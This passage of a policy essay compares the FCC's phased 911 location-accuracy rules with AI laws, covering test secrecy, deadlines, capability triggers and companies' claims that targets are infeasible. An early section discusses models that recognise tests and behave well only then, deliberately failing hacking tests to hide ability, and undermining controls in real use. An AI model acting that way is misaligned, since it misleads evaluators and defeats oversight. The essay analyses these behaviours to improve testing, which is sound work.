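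Secrecy makes it hard for outsiders to judge whether a test is good. AISI disclosed its own setup error, but a less candid tester could have kept quiet. To reduce this problem without giving the test away, testers could publish the scoring rules and some sample tasks, release each test in full once models have beaten it (unless it would help attackers), and let a rival institute inspect the current one. They would also need a steady supply of new tests, a running cost that the 911 test bed largely avoided because its cities were fixed.

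### Models that recognise a test

A phone's location system works the same way whether or not the call is a test, but AI models can sometimes detect that they are being tested. Apollo reports that this awareness affected the models' behaviour in its work with OpenAI.

Test results could be misleading if a model can tell when it is being tested. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a model misbehaves in 20 percent of the situations it believes are real and never in those it recognises as tests. If it recognises nine tests in ten, it will misbehave in only 2 percent of tests and have a 55 percent chance of passing 30 tests in a row. If it recognised none, that chance would be about one in 800. Running more tests of the same kind would measure the 2 percent rate more precisely but would not reveal the 20 percent rate.

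In its pilot at OpenAI, Apollo will try to get around this by examining whether models undermine their controls during real use inside the company, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind such behaviour. Being able to observe real use is one of the strongest arguments for embedded evaluators, since outside testers see only the situations they create.

Awareness makes a model's failures less reliable as evidence than its successes. A model can fail a hacking test on purpose to conceal its ability, but it cannot fake a successful break-in. The Astra models' successes on Zero Energy are therefore sound evidence of ability, whatever the models believed about their situation. GPT-5.6 Sol most likely failed because it was less capable, which fits its lower score on Irregular's challenges. But a rule that clears a model because it failed a test needs separate evidence that the model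 was trying.

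## Phasing in the requirements

Testing can show whether a product meets a threshold, but a regulator also has to decide when companies must meet it. The FCC spent eleven months on that question before its vote in January 2015. Most of the bargaining was over dates, percentages and which calls counted.

### How 67 percent became 40

In February 2014 the FCC proposed requiring carriers to locate 67 percent of indoor callers to within 50 metres after two years, and 80 percent after five. The carriers said nobody could meet those dates with existing technology. The agency had invited industry and public safety groups to agree on an alternative, and the chief of its public safety bureau gave the negotiators until 14 November, according to TR Daily's *APCO, NENA, Carriers Announce 911 Accord* (2014). APCO, NENA and the four national carriers announced the Roadmap that evening.

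Four other organisations, representing police chiefs, fire chiefs, sheriffs and state emergency medical officials, refused to sign. The organisations, whose members go out and look for callers, said they had seen no details until 29 October. Three of them offered their own schedule, which counted only dispatchable locations. In January 2015 the smaller carriers' association filed its version, the Parallel Path, and the national carriers amended the Roadmap twice in the eight days before the vote. The national carriers wanted the amended plan "to replace, not supplement" the rules the FCC had drafted, according to Urgent Communications' *Nationwide wireless carriers alter proposed roadmap to improve location accuracy*.

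| Schedule | Calls that count | 2 years | 3 years | 5 years | 6 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCC proposal, February 2014 | Indoor calls | 67% | none | 80% | none |
| Roadmap, November 2014 | All calls at first, then only VoLTE calls (voice over 4G) | 40% | 50% | 75% | 80% |
| Police chiefs, fire chiefs and sheriffs, November 2014 | All calls, dispatchable location only | 30% | 50% | 80% | none |
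| Parallel Path, January 2015 | All calls | 40% | 50% | 70%, or later | 80%, or later |
| Amended Roadmap, January 2015 | All calls | 40% | 50% | 60% | 80% |
| FCC rule, January 2015 | All calls | 40% | 50% | 70% | 80% |

The difference between the first row and the last is larger than it looks, because outdoor calls are easier to locate. If 56 percent of calls come from indoors and a carrier locates 95 percent of the outdoor ones, the 2014 proposal would have required it to locate 79 percent of all calls after two years. The rule did not require that much until the sixth year, so the bargaining delayed the first stage of the original plan by about four years. The FCC also counted the rule's deadlines from 3 April 2015, while the Roadmap's ran from November 2014.

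The FCC defended the change by arguing that overly aggressive deadlines could be counterproductive, and that dates the parties had negotiated were more likely to produce real improvements. Commissioner Ajit Pai called the original proposals "impractical and unrealistic". Commissioner Mignon Clyburn supported the order but would have preferred the original proposals. She quoted a 2003 newspaper report about a man whom kidnappers killed after he called 911 twice and nobody could trace him. The report said that carriers would have tracking technology by 2005, and Clyburn thought little had changed since.

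The carriers had a fair case against the two-year deadline, since even the best product in the San Francisco tests had narrowly missed the proposed standard in cities. But that doesn't justify a first benchmark as low as 40 percent, which a carrier with good outdoor technology could meet without locating any indoor callers. The FCC expected that small and rural carriers would need to spend little to meet the first two benchmarks. Those benchmarks were mainly useful as practice, because carriers had to start collecting live call data and certifying their results before the requirements became hard to meet.

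By contrast, the rival public safety schedule was probably too strict. It started at only 30 percent but accepted only a checked address, and ten years later very few calls arrived with one. Carriers might have tried harder under that rule, but they probably could not have reached the required 80 percent in five years. Several interested parties had opposed the final order's schedule, although all agreed that accurate locations mattered. CommLawBlog, a blog on communications law, still described the order as reflecting a consensus among all of them.

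### The five-year figure

The five-year benchmark changed more than any other. The Roadmap first set it at 75 percent of VoLTE calls, but in 2014 nobody knew how many calls would travel over VoLTE by then. If VoLTE carried half of all calls, a carrier could meet the benchmark by locating 37.5 percent of all callers, fewer than the 50 percent it had to locate two years earlier. The benchmark would have guaranteed progress only if VoLTE carried more than two-thirds of calls. People who kept older phones would have had no guarantee, and the FCC cited the risk of leaving them behind as a reason for going further than the Roadmap.

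On 21 January the national carriers agreed to count every call instead of only VoLTE calls, but they lowered the figure from 75 percent to 60 percent and moved the 80 percent deadline from six years to seven. Two days later they restored the six-year deadline. Requiring 60 percent of all calls was stricter than requiring 75 percent of VoLTE calls as long as VoLTE carried less than 80 percent of the total.

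The FCC set the figure at 70 percent without explaining the choice in its discussion of the timetable. The figure probably came from the Parallel Path, in which the small carriers had offered 70 percent. The FCC noted in the order that this was "more aggressive" than the national carriers' 60 percent, and it would have been awkward to require less of Verizon than of a rural carrier. The small carriers' offer came with a condition about VoLTE, which the FCC did not extend to the national carriers.

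### Phasing by place, carrier and technology

The schedule included more than rising percentages. The table shows its main stages, counted in years from the date the rule took effect. The FCC added the last two stages in 2020.

| Years | National carriers | Smaller carriers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | Implementation plan; first live call data | First live call data; plan due six months later |
| 2 | 40% of calls | 40% of calls |
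| 3 | 50% of calls; raw pressure readings; proposed height limit | 50% of calls; raw pressure readings |
| 5 | 70% of calls | 70%, or six months after starting VoLTE if later |
| 6 | 80% of calls; address or height in the 25 largest markets | 80%, or one year after starting VoLTE if later |
| 7 | | Address or height in the 25 largest markets |
| 8 | Address or height in the 50 largest markets | |
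| 9 | | Address or height in the 50 largest markets |
| 10 | Address or height nationwide | |
| 11 | | Address or height nationwide |

A carrier could meet the height stages by deploying height technology that reached 80 percent of a market's population. If it chose dispatchable location instead, the carriers' address database had to list one indoor reference point, such as a Wi-Fi router, for every four residents, on the reasoning that several people share each point.

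The FCC started with the largest markets, so the first investment went to places with many tall buildings, where knowing a caller's height is most useful. Polaris objected that the 50 largest markets left out two-thirds of state capitals. The FCC replied that it expected dispatchable location to make a national height requirement unnecessary. That did not happen, and in 2020 the agency extended the requirement to the whole country.

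According to the industry group iCERT, CTIA and the national carriers asked in June 2020 to meet the 2021 deadline across the whole country instead of only in the top 25 markets. T-Mobile's version, which had lower accuracy targets, would have helped callers in small towns but allowed less accurate locations for callers in Manhattan towers. The FCC kept its schedule, which favoured the callers whose height above ground was hardest to estimate.

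The FCC had phased in its older outdoor rules by county or call centre area. Under the 2010 rules, carriers that used their networks to locate callers had to meet the 100-metre limit in 60 percent of these areas after one year. Those areas also had to contain at least 70 percent of the people the carrier covered, so a carrier could not choose only sparsely populated ones. Phasing by place needs a condition like this whenever the company picks the places.

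Small carriers got more time because they depend on equipment designed for larger ones. SouthernLINC, a regional carrier, said that the necessary technology and vendor support generally reached small firms only after the national carriers had finished. The Rural Wireless Association wanted no indoor requirements for small carriers until global standards existed. The FCC gave them an extra year for the height deadlines but refused the same extension for raw pressure readings, because these were required only from phones that could already send them and no carrier had to sell such phones. The agency also refused to phase in the horizontal limits by population density, since satellite positioning already worked well in rural areas.

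The VoLTE extension was the riskiest concession. The FCC set small carriers' 70 and 80 percent deadlines at the later of a fixed date and a set period after the carrier began offering VoLTE. Read literally, the rule never imposes these deadlines on a carrier that never adopts VoLTE, and adopting it brings them closer. Commercial pressure to modernise probably limited the damage, but it is a mistake to let a company control the event that triggers its deadline unless a final date applies regardless.

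### Progress reports and fallbacks

A regulator that sets only a distant deadline gets little warning if companies fall behind. The FCC therefore required each national carrier to submit an implementation plan after 18 months, a progress report after three years, and a certificate within 60 days of every benchmark. The plan also had to describe how the carriers were testing height technology, 18 months before they had to propose a limit.

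These reports are easy to write, so a company can file a confident plan and still fail. The live call data were harder to embellish because they recorded the method used to locate each call. Data collection began six months before the first benchmark, early enough for the FCC to notice a carrier that relied on antenna locations for most of its callers.

Under the original Roadmap, the carriers would have started on a height system only after the signatories had judged dispatchable location to be off track. Parties that wanted to avoid paying for a height system would have helped decide whether they needed one. The FCC instead gave both methods the same deadlines, so a carrier could use either one but could not wait for a judgment on dispatchable location before starting on height. This mattered because the carriers' address database later failed.

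### When the AI laws start

Legislators have phased in the AI laws by deciding which duties start first and which companies those duties cover. None of the laws sets a required score that could rise over time.

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, three months after the governor signed it. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027. So does Illinois's SB 315, but its most demanding duty, an annual independent audit, begins only in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). In Congress, the draft SAFE AI Act would allow 18 months before most of its measures take effect, as the news site Transformer reported in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026).

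The EU has the longest schedule. Its AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and the bans on certain uses took effect six months later. Developers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. For models that were on the market before the duties began, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

The Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as software that screens job applicants, were due to start in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were late. Under the proposal, the rules would start six months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other support were ready, and by December 2027 at the latest. The European Parliament and the member states' governments both preferred a fixed start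 date of December 2027.

Like the VoLTE extension, the Commission's proposal tied a deadline to an event that might come late. But the Commission also set a final date, which the FCC did not do for small carriers.

Requirements that take more work mostly get longer deadlines. A large developer that already had a safety framework could publish it within three months of SB 53's signing. Audits take longer because almost no firms are qualified to do them. The FCC followed a similar order, asking for a test bed within a year, data after 18 months and accuracy after that. It also gave small carriers more time, while New York and California exempt developers below $500 million in annual revenue from their main duties. An exemption suits a law aimed at the largest models, but the law needs another test to cover a small company that trains a very capable one.

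### The speed of AI progress

METR's November 2026 update found that AI time horizons, which measure the length of task a model can complete, were doubling about every 3.6 months. If that pace held, the growth over a waiting period of *m* months would be:

Growth = 2^(*m* ÷ 3.6)

Eighteen months is enough time for five doublings, or 32-fold growth. The next table applies the same calculation to each waiting period. It assumes a constant rate, even for periods that began before METR measured that rate, and is not a forecast.

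| Waiting period | Months | Growth at METR's pace |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, signature to start | 3 | 1.8-fold |
| Illinois SB 315, signature to start | 5 to 6 | About 3-fold |
| RAISE Act, signature to start | 12 | 10-fold |
| EU duties for general-purpose models | 12 | 10-fold |
| Illinois SB 315, signature to first audits | At least 17 | At least 26-fold |
| Draft SAFE AI Act, most measures | 18 | 32-fold |
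| EU enforcement for general-purpose models | 24 | About 100-fold |
| EU deadline for older general-purpose models | 36 | About 1,000-fold |
| FCC's final horizontal benchmark | 72 | About 1,000,000-fold |

The best public models METR has tested reach up to 27 hours, so 32-fold growth would bring them to 864 hours, or about five months of full-time work. Twenty doublings would mean roughly 14,000 years of full-time work. Nobody can sensibly plan for that number, which is useful only for showing how far six years lies beyond the range of the trend.

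The result depends heavily on the doubling time. METR's figures of about an hour in March 2025 and 27 hours in November 2026 imply a doubling every 4.2 months, though they come from different sets of tasks. At that rate, time horizons would grow 20-fold in 18 months. If doubling took 7.2 months, twice METR's current estimate, they would grow just under 6-fold. Even then, the models in use when the draft SAFE AI Act's measures started would differ greatly from those its sponsors had in mind. Time horizons also mostly measure software work, so a 32-fold increase does not mean a model is 32 times as dangerous.

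The FCC could use a six-year schedule because its problem was changing slowly. Between 2007 and 2014, the share of American homes with only mobile phones doubled about every 4.4 years, which is roughly 15 times the doubling time of AI time horizons.

If a law has an 18-month wait before it takes effect, a test score written into it will probably be out of date by then. A duty to publish a safety framework won't be, though the public goes without the framework in the meantime. A long lead time is therefore a reason to let a regulator set the figures shortly before the duty begins, as the FCC did when it put off the height limit.

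### Fixed dates or measured capability

A law can instead impose a duty once a model reaches a certain level of ability. Most company frameworks work this way. The advantage is that safeguards take effect when the danger appears, however fast AI progresses.

Fixed dates help other organisations prepare. In the 911 case, APCO argued that call centres were unlikely to pay for equipment that could handle heights unless they knew that carriers would start sending them by a certain date. Audit firms and government testers likewise have to hire people and build test networks before there is any work for them, which is hard to budget for if a requirement starts "when a model becomes dangerous". A fixed date also requires no measurement, so a company can't delay the requirement by testing badly or not at all.

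With a capability trigger, the company that runs the tests can partly control when its own duties begin, just as a small carrier can decide when to offer VoLTE. A model may also hide what it can do. An outside tester should therefore decide whether the trigger has been reached, and should be able to run tests without the company's invitation.

Triggers also leave little time to prepare. OpenAI released Astra 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical for cybersecurity. A company that only began building new safeguards at the announcement would have had to delay its model or release it without them.

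The remedy is to set a warning level below the threshold, at a distance that depends on the doubling time. Suppose testers examine a company's models every three months and new safeguards take six months to build. A model could pass the warning level just after a test and go undetected for three months, so the company needs nine months of notice. At METR's pace, nine months is 2.5 doublings, or 5.7-fold growth. If the threshold were a time horizon of 100 hours, the warning level would need to be about 18 hours. A regulator who assumed a doubling time of 7.2 months would set it at 42 hours, which would give only four and a half months' notice if growth followed METR's pace.

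A warning level this low will produce false alarms, because some models will exceed it and never approach the threshold. The burden is moderate if the warning requires only preparation, such as a written plan and a date by which the safeguards will be ready. The FCC asked carriers for much the same thing in their 18-month reports.

For capability thresholds, combining fixed dates with warning levels can offset the weaknesses of each. Legislators can set fixed dates for creating testers, auditors and reporting channels, which take about as long to build however fast the models improve. Safeguards can become due when a model reaches the warning level or on a fixed date, whichever is earlier. The fixed date protects the public if testers fail to notice that a model has reached the warning level. But it will also make some companies pay for safeguards their models do not yet need, which is a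 good reason to apply it only to the largest developers.

Reliability thresholds are better suited to phasing in over time, but starting as low as 40 percent makes sense only where the alternative is nothing at all. Software that replaces a competent pharmacist should be as reliable as the pharmacist from the first stage. The regulator can then phase in the software by location, as the FCC phased in its requirements by market, starting with a few hospitals where pharmacists still check the results.

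Deadlines can slip whether they are set by date or by capability trigger. Parliament and governments had to debate the EU's delay in public, and the FCC had to take comments and vote before it could change a benchmark. But Anthropic decided on its own to drop cyberattacks from its policy. If a law relies on capability triggers, changing a trigger should require as much public debate as changing a date.

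## Judging claims that a target cannot be met

A company that wants a later date or a weaker requirement usually argues that nobody can meet the current one. Carriers told the FCC this before nearly every 911 deadline. They were sometimes right, and the FCC gave way several times. Twice, the method carriers proposed instead also failed.

### The waivers of 2001

Carriers had helped choose the first deadline. In February 1996 their trade association and public safety groups proposed giving carriers five years to start locating callers precisely, and the FCC set the date at 1 October 2001. It later relaxed the schedule for carriers whose phones would determine their own location. These carriers had to start selling location-capable phones by October 2001, sell only those phones by the end of 2002, and get them to 95 percent of their customers by the end of 2005. Commissioner Michael Copps recounted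 this history in a partial dissent published with the FCC's 2001 decisions.

In 2000 the FCC refused to give all carriers a longer delay but allowed individual carriers to ask for waivers. The FCC's *Request for Waiver by Sprint Spectrum L.P. d/b/a Sprint PCS* (2001) explains that a request had to be narrow and detailed, and to show how the carrier would eventually comply in full. The carrier also had to list the methods it had considered and explain why none would work. It could not delay using a method that was available and feasible.

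The FCC (2001) received more than 70 requests. It decided the largest ones on 2 October, the day after the deadline, and conditionally approved plans from five national carriers. The table compares four of them, using the dates in Copps's dissent.

| Carrier | First location-capable phone | Sells only such phones from | Main reason for needing relief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sprint | October 2001 | End of 2002 | Late switching software from two suppliers |
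| Cingular (newer network) | October 2001 | October 2002 | No satellite phones for its type of network |
| Verizon | After the deadline | End of 2003 | First technology failed; late Motorola switches |
| Nextel | December 2002 | December 2004 | Motorola was its only supplier |

AT&T Wireless told the FCC that meeting the schedule was nearly impossible for many carriers, including itself and Sprint. But Sprint needed very little relief. It asked to equip 10 percent of newly activated phones by the end of 2001 instead of 25 percent, and the FCC gave it until July 2002 to reach 25 percent. Sprint supplied statements from both suppliers about the late software, and it did not ask for lower accuracy or a later final date. Public safety groups still objected that Sprint had put its upgrade to third-generation service first.

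Copps voted against the Verizon and Nextel waivers. Verizon wanted an extra year to stop selling older phones, although it used similar technology to Sprint. The comparison with Sprint is good evidence that the original date was possible. Late switches could explain why Verizon's network was not ready, but not why its shops were still selling phones that would never work with it. Nextel had a better excuse because only Motorola made its phones. Copps accepted that suppliers could cause short delays, but thought carriers could use money and contracts to speed them up.

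He also doubted that Nextel could reach 95 percent by the end of 2005, only a year after it stopped selling older phones. If half its customers still had older phones in December 2004, nine in ten of those customers would have had to switch within 13 months. The FCC kept the 2005 date anyway.

Sprint merged with Nextel in 2005 and asked for two more years to meet the deadline for location-capable phones. The FCC's *Request for Waiver of Location-Capable Handset Penetration Deadline by Sprint Nextel Corporation* (2007) records that 81.3 percent of its customers had such phones at the deadline. The company blamed customers who liked their old phones and a software fault that had disabled location on about 4.7 million Nextel phones in July 2004. But it estimated that it would have reached only 88 percent without the fault. It had expected to reach 95 percent among customers on Sprint's original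 network.

The FCC refused the extension, and in August 2007 it proposed a fine of $1,325,000, according to the FCC's *Daily Digest* (2007). The FCC was right to give Sprint more time in 2001, because Sprint's delay was short and well documented. The Nextel waiver was a mistake because it let Nextel sell old phones until the end of 2004, which used up most of the time Nextel needed to meet the final deadline.

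### A technology that was expected to improve

Cingular and VoiceStream (later T-Mobile) chose a method called E-OTD, in which the phone times signals from several cell sites. Cingular argued that nothing else would be ready for its newer network. E-OTD could then meet the looser limit for network-based methods, 100 metres for 67 percent of calls, and Cingular promised 50 metres by October 2003. Other carriers and equipment makers supported Cingular's claim, while public safety groups asked whether it had evaluated the alternatives fairly.

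The best evidence came from VoiceStream, whose trials had reached an accuracy of 70 metres. VoiceStream already had a waiver that accepted lower accuracy in return for a faster rollout, but in July 2001 it told the FCC it would miss the rollout dates. The FCC's *Request for Waiver by Cingular Wireless LLC* (2001) treated this admission as support for Cingular's slower schedule, though it could equally have been a warning about the technology.

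The FCC sensibly required Cingular to switch to a technology that met the 50-metre limit if E-OTD did not meet it by October 2003. Six weeks after the FCC set this condition, Cingular was asking for new dates for its phones. AT&T Wireless and Cingular then abandoned E-OTD because it was not accurate enough, and T-Mobile followed in March 2003, according to Phone Scoop's *T-Mobile Ditches E-OTD, Joins TDOA Camp for E-911* (2003).

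All three turned to a method in which the network compares the times at which several cell sites receive the phone's signal. Cingular had already chosen a system of this kind, from TruePosition, for its older network. Phone Scoop's *Cingular and TruePosition Annouce Successful E911 Test* (December 2001) reported that the system had met the FCC's limits in a test on that network. The test weakens the claim that E-OTD was the only option, though it does not prove that the system would have worked on Cingular's newer network in 2001.

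The replacement did not satisfy the FCC's original condition. The FCC's settlement with the company, *Cingular Wireless LLC* (2003), applied the network-based limit of 100 metres instead of 50, which quadruples the area crews may have to search. It also set dates for equipping up to 8,000 cell sites, with payments rising from $337,500 for the first missed date to $1.35 million for the third. In *T-Mobile USA, Inc* (2003), T-Mobile accepted a similar schedule with higher payments.

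The FCC's decision to relax the distance requirement was defensible, because a network method also locates customers with old phones and the 50-metre alternative did not yet exist for these networks. But the FCC had accepted a forecast as evidence that Cingular could comply. Both settlements record that the carriers were again relying on their vendors' assurances.

### The 2007 order and the courts

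In 2007 carriers were averaging their results over whole states or larger areas. The FCC ordered them to meet the limits within each call centre's area by September 2012, and they replied that the technology could not meet them there.

The FCC's most direct answer to such claims is in the order, printed in the Federal Register (2008). The FCC said that carriers had a financial interest in calling any meaningful requirement impossible, and that they too often "blur the distinction between that which is infeasible" and that which costs more money. It also argued that five years was long enough, and set intermediate targets. By September 2010, for example, a carrier with a 50-metre limit had to achieve accuracy of 75 metres or better in every call centre's area.

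Distinguishing impossible targets from expensive ones is useful, but the FCC had little evidence about which kind this was. It stated that many areas could comply with existing technology and more spending, but cited no test results for particular areas. It also reasoned that if carriers could meet the limits across a small state, they could meet them in each call centre's area nationwide. That does not follow, because good results in some parts of a small state can also offset bad results in others.

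RCR Wireless reported that Commissioner Jonathan Adelstein, who dissented in part, complained that the draft had circulated only days before the vote. Commissioner Robert McDowell voted in favour but feared the benchmarks might be "unachievable at best". Copps admitted that the FCC's studies were unfinished and that public safety groups had suggested the benchmarks only days earlier, but he supported the order because he thought the two sides would rarely agree on a timetable. Few companies backed the rules apart from Polaris and TruePosition, which sold location technology.

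The Rural Cellular Association and T-Mobile went to court, arguing that the deadlines were impossible to meet, according to Courthouse News. In March 2008 the court suspended the order without ruling on that claim. *Appeals court freezes FCC ruling on E-911* (RCR Wireless, 2008) reports that the judges relied on "serious problems with the notice", meaning that the FCC had not properly told the companies what it was considering.

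Carriers then accepted much of what the order had demanded. After APCO and NENA agreed to measurement by county, Verizon, Sprint Nextel and AT&T proposed county-based rules by September 2008. That November, Verizon and Sprint Nextel accepted their own proposals as conditions for FCC approval of two deals. T-Mobile agreed to a modified version in 2010. The FCC found that by then the major carriers either already had to meet most of these terms or said they could do so with existing technology.

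The carriers' objection was therefore partly justified. Call centre areas are often smaller than counties, and the final rules allowed exclusions for difficult places and gave carriers eight years to comply. But the target they had called impossible turned out to be largely achievable when measured by county and with more time. The rushed vote delayed the rules by three years, because the FCC did not issue its replacement order until September 2010.

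### The 2014 dispute over 50 metres

In 2014 vendors and carriers disagreed about whether any technology could locate 67 percent of indoor callers to within 50 metres in two years. The carriers, who doubted it, had the better case. In the independent San Francisco tests, the best product slightly missed the 50-metre limit in cities and met it elsewhere. NextNav and Polaris claimed better results for newer versions, but no shared test had confirmed them.

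The two-year deadline also left little time to replace phones. NextNav's method needed a new receiver in each phone, and Sprint Nextel's experience showed how slowly customers change phones. Suppose half of callers had the new receiver after two years, and it located all of them. If satellites located 23 percent of the rest, as they had indoors in urban San Francisco, the carrier would locate 61.5 percent of indoor callers and miss the target. TruePosition's network method did not need a new receiver in each phone, but it had missed the target in its own urban tests.

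The FCC relaxed the deadlines and the rules on which calls counted, but kept the 50-metre limit. It was right to allow more time, because the carriers' claim rested on independent test results and on the time needed to replace phones. The evidence did not require the FCC to drop the separate indoor measure, which did not depend on how fast products could reach customers.

### The 2019 objections to 3 metres

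In 2019 the objections to the 3-metre height limit came mainly from technology companies that the rule would not bind. The FCC rejected all the objections.

| Objector | Claim | FCC's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Start at 4 metres and tighten to 3 by 2023 | Two vendors could already meet 3 metres |
| Google and Qualcomm | Too little testing in extreme cold | Polaris did about as well in a Chicago winter as elsewhere; more winter data would take at least another year |
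| Google | Too little testing in rural areas | Most rural buildings have one or two storeys |
| T-Mobile | Too few kinds of phone, especially older ones | The test administrator had chosen 12 varied phones |
| Apple | Test conditions differed from real use | Testing covered several regions and building types and followed industry guidelines |

Google's request amounted to a limit that its own product would have met more easily. Its Android location service had not yet completed the height tests, and when it did, it missed 3 metres in most types of area. Under the bell-curve assumptions used for the other limits, a product that just meets 4 metres finds the right floor about 42 percent of the time, compared with 55 percent at 3 metres. Google did have a serious argument, since its service was already on nearly every Android phone and a strict limit might exclude the easiest product to deploy.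 But two suppliers could meet the 3-metre limit, so the FCC had no need to loosen it for a third.

The FCC had a sound answer to the objection about cold weather. NextNav had not tested in the Chicago winter, but a competitor using the same kind of sensor had, and the competitor's accuracy hardly changed. Boulder's emergency telephone authority added that worse results in rare weather would not justify withholding a product that worked in ordinary weather.

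The FCC responded to T-Mobile's concern about older phones by pointing to the variety of phones tested, but all of them were recent models. The lack of older phones in the tests mattered less than T-Mobile suggested, because the rule covered only phones that could supply a height and customers would replace many old phones before 2023.

Apple's objection has held up best. The FCC replied mostly by describing who had written the test procedures and who had advised on them, which shows that the process was careful but not that the results would carry over to real calls. Six years later, the FCC itself cited doubts about whether the test bed resembled real conditions. The FCC could have adopted the limit on schedule and also required checks of reported heights in ordinary buildings during the first year of service.

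Several carriers that had to comply with the rule supported it. AT&T wanted the certainty, and Verizon called 3 metres "a good target" for phones with the necessary capability. The FCC wrote that requests for delay "ring hollow" when the companies responsible for complying were asking it to go ahead.

### The database that closed

The carriers' preferred method failed soon afterwards. It depended on the National Emergency Address Database, their planned list of indoor Wi-Fi and Bluetooth devices, which ceased operations some time after the FCC adopted the height limit in November 2019. Reporting a height, which had been the fallback, became the main way to comply.

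Nobody had examined the address plan with the rigor the carriers demanded for the height products. In 2014 the carriers argued that satellite and beacon technologies were unproven, while offering a database that did not exist. The FCC was right to keep a fallback with its own deadline instead of waiting for the address plan to fail.

APCO, by contrast, wanted the FCC to demand more of the address method by requiring carriers to send a dispatchable location with a minimum percentage of calls. The FCC refused because APCO had not shown that any percentage was feasible. The FCC also let carriers use other databases that met the same requirements. From January 2022, it required carriers to send a dispatchable location whenever that was technically feasible and cost-effective.

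The FCC was consistent in asking public safety groups for the same kind of evidence it asked of carriers. But the duty it chose has a weakness, because the carrier is the first to judge what is feasible and cost-effective. By 2025, very few calls arrived with a dispatchable location. If the FCC had required a small percentage of calls to include one, and raised that percentage as results came in, it would at least have had something to check.

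### The carriers' petition of September 2020

Six months before the first height deadline, CTIA petitioned the FCC to reconsider. It argued that the pandemic had stopped the testing needed to validate height products, and that vendors' promises "have not panned out". It proposed relying on the location services built into phone operating systems, which it called a "viable path" to providing heights nationwide.

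This was the strongest form of a claim the carriers had made several times. The pandemic had interrupted a planned round of tests, through no fault of the carriers. Phone operating systems could reach far more callers than a new beacon network. The carriers had also backed the 3-metre limit in 2019, so their change of mind might have reflected what they learned while trying to meet it.

The FCC refused CTIA's request in January 2021, less than three months before the deadline. It found that CTIA was repeating arguments the FCC had already rejected, and that the request came too late because the deadlines had been set in 2015. It pointed out that any carrier could seek a waiver for hardship caused by the pandemic, but CTIA had given no details about any particular carrier to support a waiver. The rule also let carriers use phone operating systems, provided the results met the limit.

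The FCC was right to refuse a general delay, because CTIA's petition treated every carrier's difficulties as the same without describing any of them. But the FCC based its view that the deadline was feasible on earlier test-bed results, which could not show how quickly carriers could put the products into millions of phones. In June 2021 it announced settlements with AT&T, T-Mobile and Verizon, which agreed to start sending height estimates within days. Some of CTIA's doubts about accuracy were also justified, since many of the height estimates reaching call centres in 2025 were still imprecise.

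### Testing a claim of impossibility

The table sets out what the FCC could have known at the time of each dispute.

| Claim | Had independent tests shown the target could be met? | Did the companies bound by the rule agree that it could not be met? | FCC's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001: phones and networks not ready | Little shared testing | No, Sprint promised more than Verizon with similar technology | Waived early dates, kept the final one |
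| 2007: limits unworkable in each call centre's area | No published results by area | Largely | Rejected it, then lost in court on procedure |
| 2014: 67% of indoor calls within 50 metres in two years | Not in cities | Yes | Gave more time and counted outdoor calls too |
| 2019: 3 metres needs more testing | Yes for NextNav; Polaris only after recalculation | No, AT&T and Verizon backed the limit | Rejected it |
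| 2020: vendors have not delivered | Yes in the test bed, little evidence from service | Mostly | Rejected it, offered individual waivers |

Independent tests are the best evidence, but they can show that a product works without showing that a company can install it in time. A regulator should therefore assess performance and deployment separately. In 2014 the carriers were largely right about deployment, but only slightly right about performance.

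Disagreement among companies about whether a target can be met is useful evidence and easy to observe. Companies have an interest in easy rules, so a company's statement that it can meet a target deserves more weight than a competitor's claim that it can't. This doesn't always hold, because a strict rule can help a company that is ahead of its competitors. Agreement is weaker evidence, especially when it comes through a trade association, because the members may have disagreed in private.

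Asking who gains from delay helps a regulator decide which claims to check, but it doesn't show whether those claims are true. Carriers saved money by waiting and vendors made money from early deadlines, so both had reasons to exaggerate. The carriers' financial interest was as strong in 2014, when they were largely right, as it was in 2001.

Regulators should examine a company's proposed alternative as carefully as the target. The FCC trusted E-OTD and the address database more than the evidence justified, perhaps because the companies that had to comply had proposed them. It limited the damage with a fallback in both cases, though it later weakened the one for E-OTD.

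A waiver is usually the best response when only one company has the problem. In 2010 a small carrier, Corr Wireless, wanted blanket exceptions for rural areas. APCO and NENA preferred waivers because they said the exceptions would leave much of the country with only the antenna's location. But waivers take time to judge. In 2001 the FCC had more than 70 requests before it and was ruling on the national carriers' schedules after the deadline had passed. A regulator should set a closing date for applications several months before the requirement takes effect.

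### Claims that AI rules are premature

AI companies have made similar arguments. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and the AI developer Mistral, asked the EU to pause the AI Act's main duties for two years. Meta refused to sign the code of practice for general-purpose models, complaining that it contained "measures which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act". Showing that the code's measures are feasible would not answer Meta's complaint, which was about legal authority and uncertainty.

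The request for a pause rested partly on feasibility. The strongest feasibility argument was that a company cannot prove compliance with a standard that nobody has written, and the technical standards for high-risk uses were late. The argument is weaker for general-purpose models, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft all signed the code, as did Mistral, which had asked for the pause. The EU kept the August 2025 start for those models and moved to delay the high-risk rules, which roughly matched the evidence.

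The case against numeric capability thresholds is more serious. A score written into law can go out of date within months, as Astra's perfect result on a hacking benchmark showed. A model's score also depends on the software connected to it. A number chosen too early could reassure the public about the wrong thing and lead developers to prepare for that one test. Even Anthropic, which has more experience with such thresholds than most, has struggled to tell whether a model has passed its lower weapons threshold.

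Whether this argument succeeds depends on the danger being measured. For a capability threshold, a regulator should ask whether it is feasible to measure the ability and build the safeguards that the threshold triggers. Whether a developer can reach the level is irrelevant, because reaching it is not the goal.

| What a rule would measure | Independent evidence that measurement is possible | What developers already do | Is a number premature? |
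|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on computer networks | AISI has run models from several companies on the same simulated networks | OpenAI and Google DeepMind have cyber thresholds; Anthropic dropped the category | No, if a regulator can update the test |
| Speeding up AI research | METR has assessed it from inside Anthropic | Anthropic uses a doubling and OpenAI a fivefold rate | No, though the cause is hard to establish |
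| Help with biological weapons | Outsiders can repeat tests of knowledge, but not the fuller trials | All three use words | Largely yes |
| Strength of safeguards | No agreed scale for comparing companies | Anthropic promises no decline from its first classifiers | Yes for a common figure, no for a common test |

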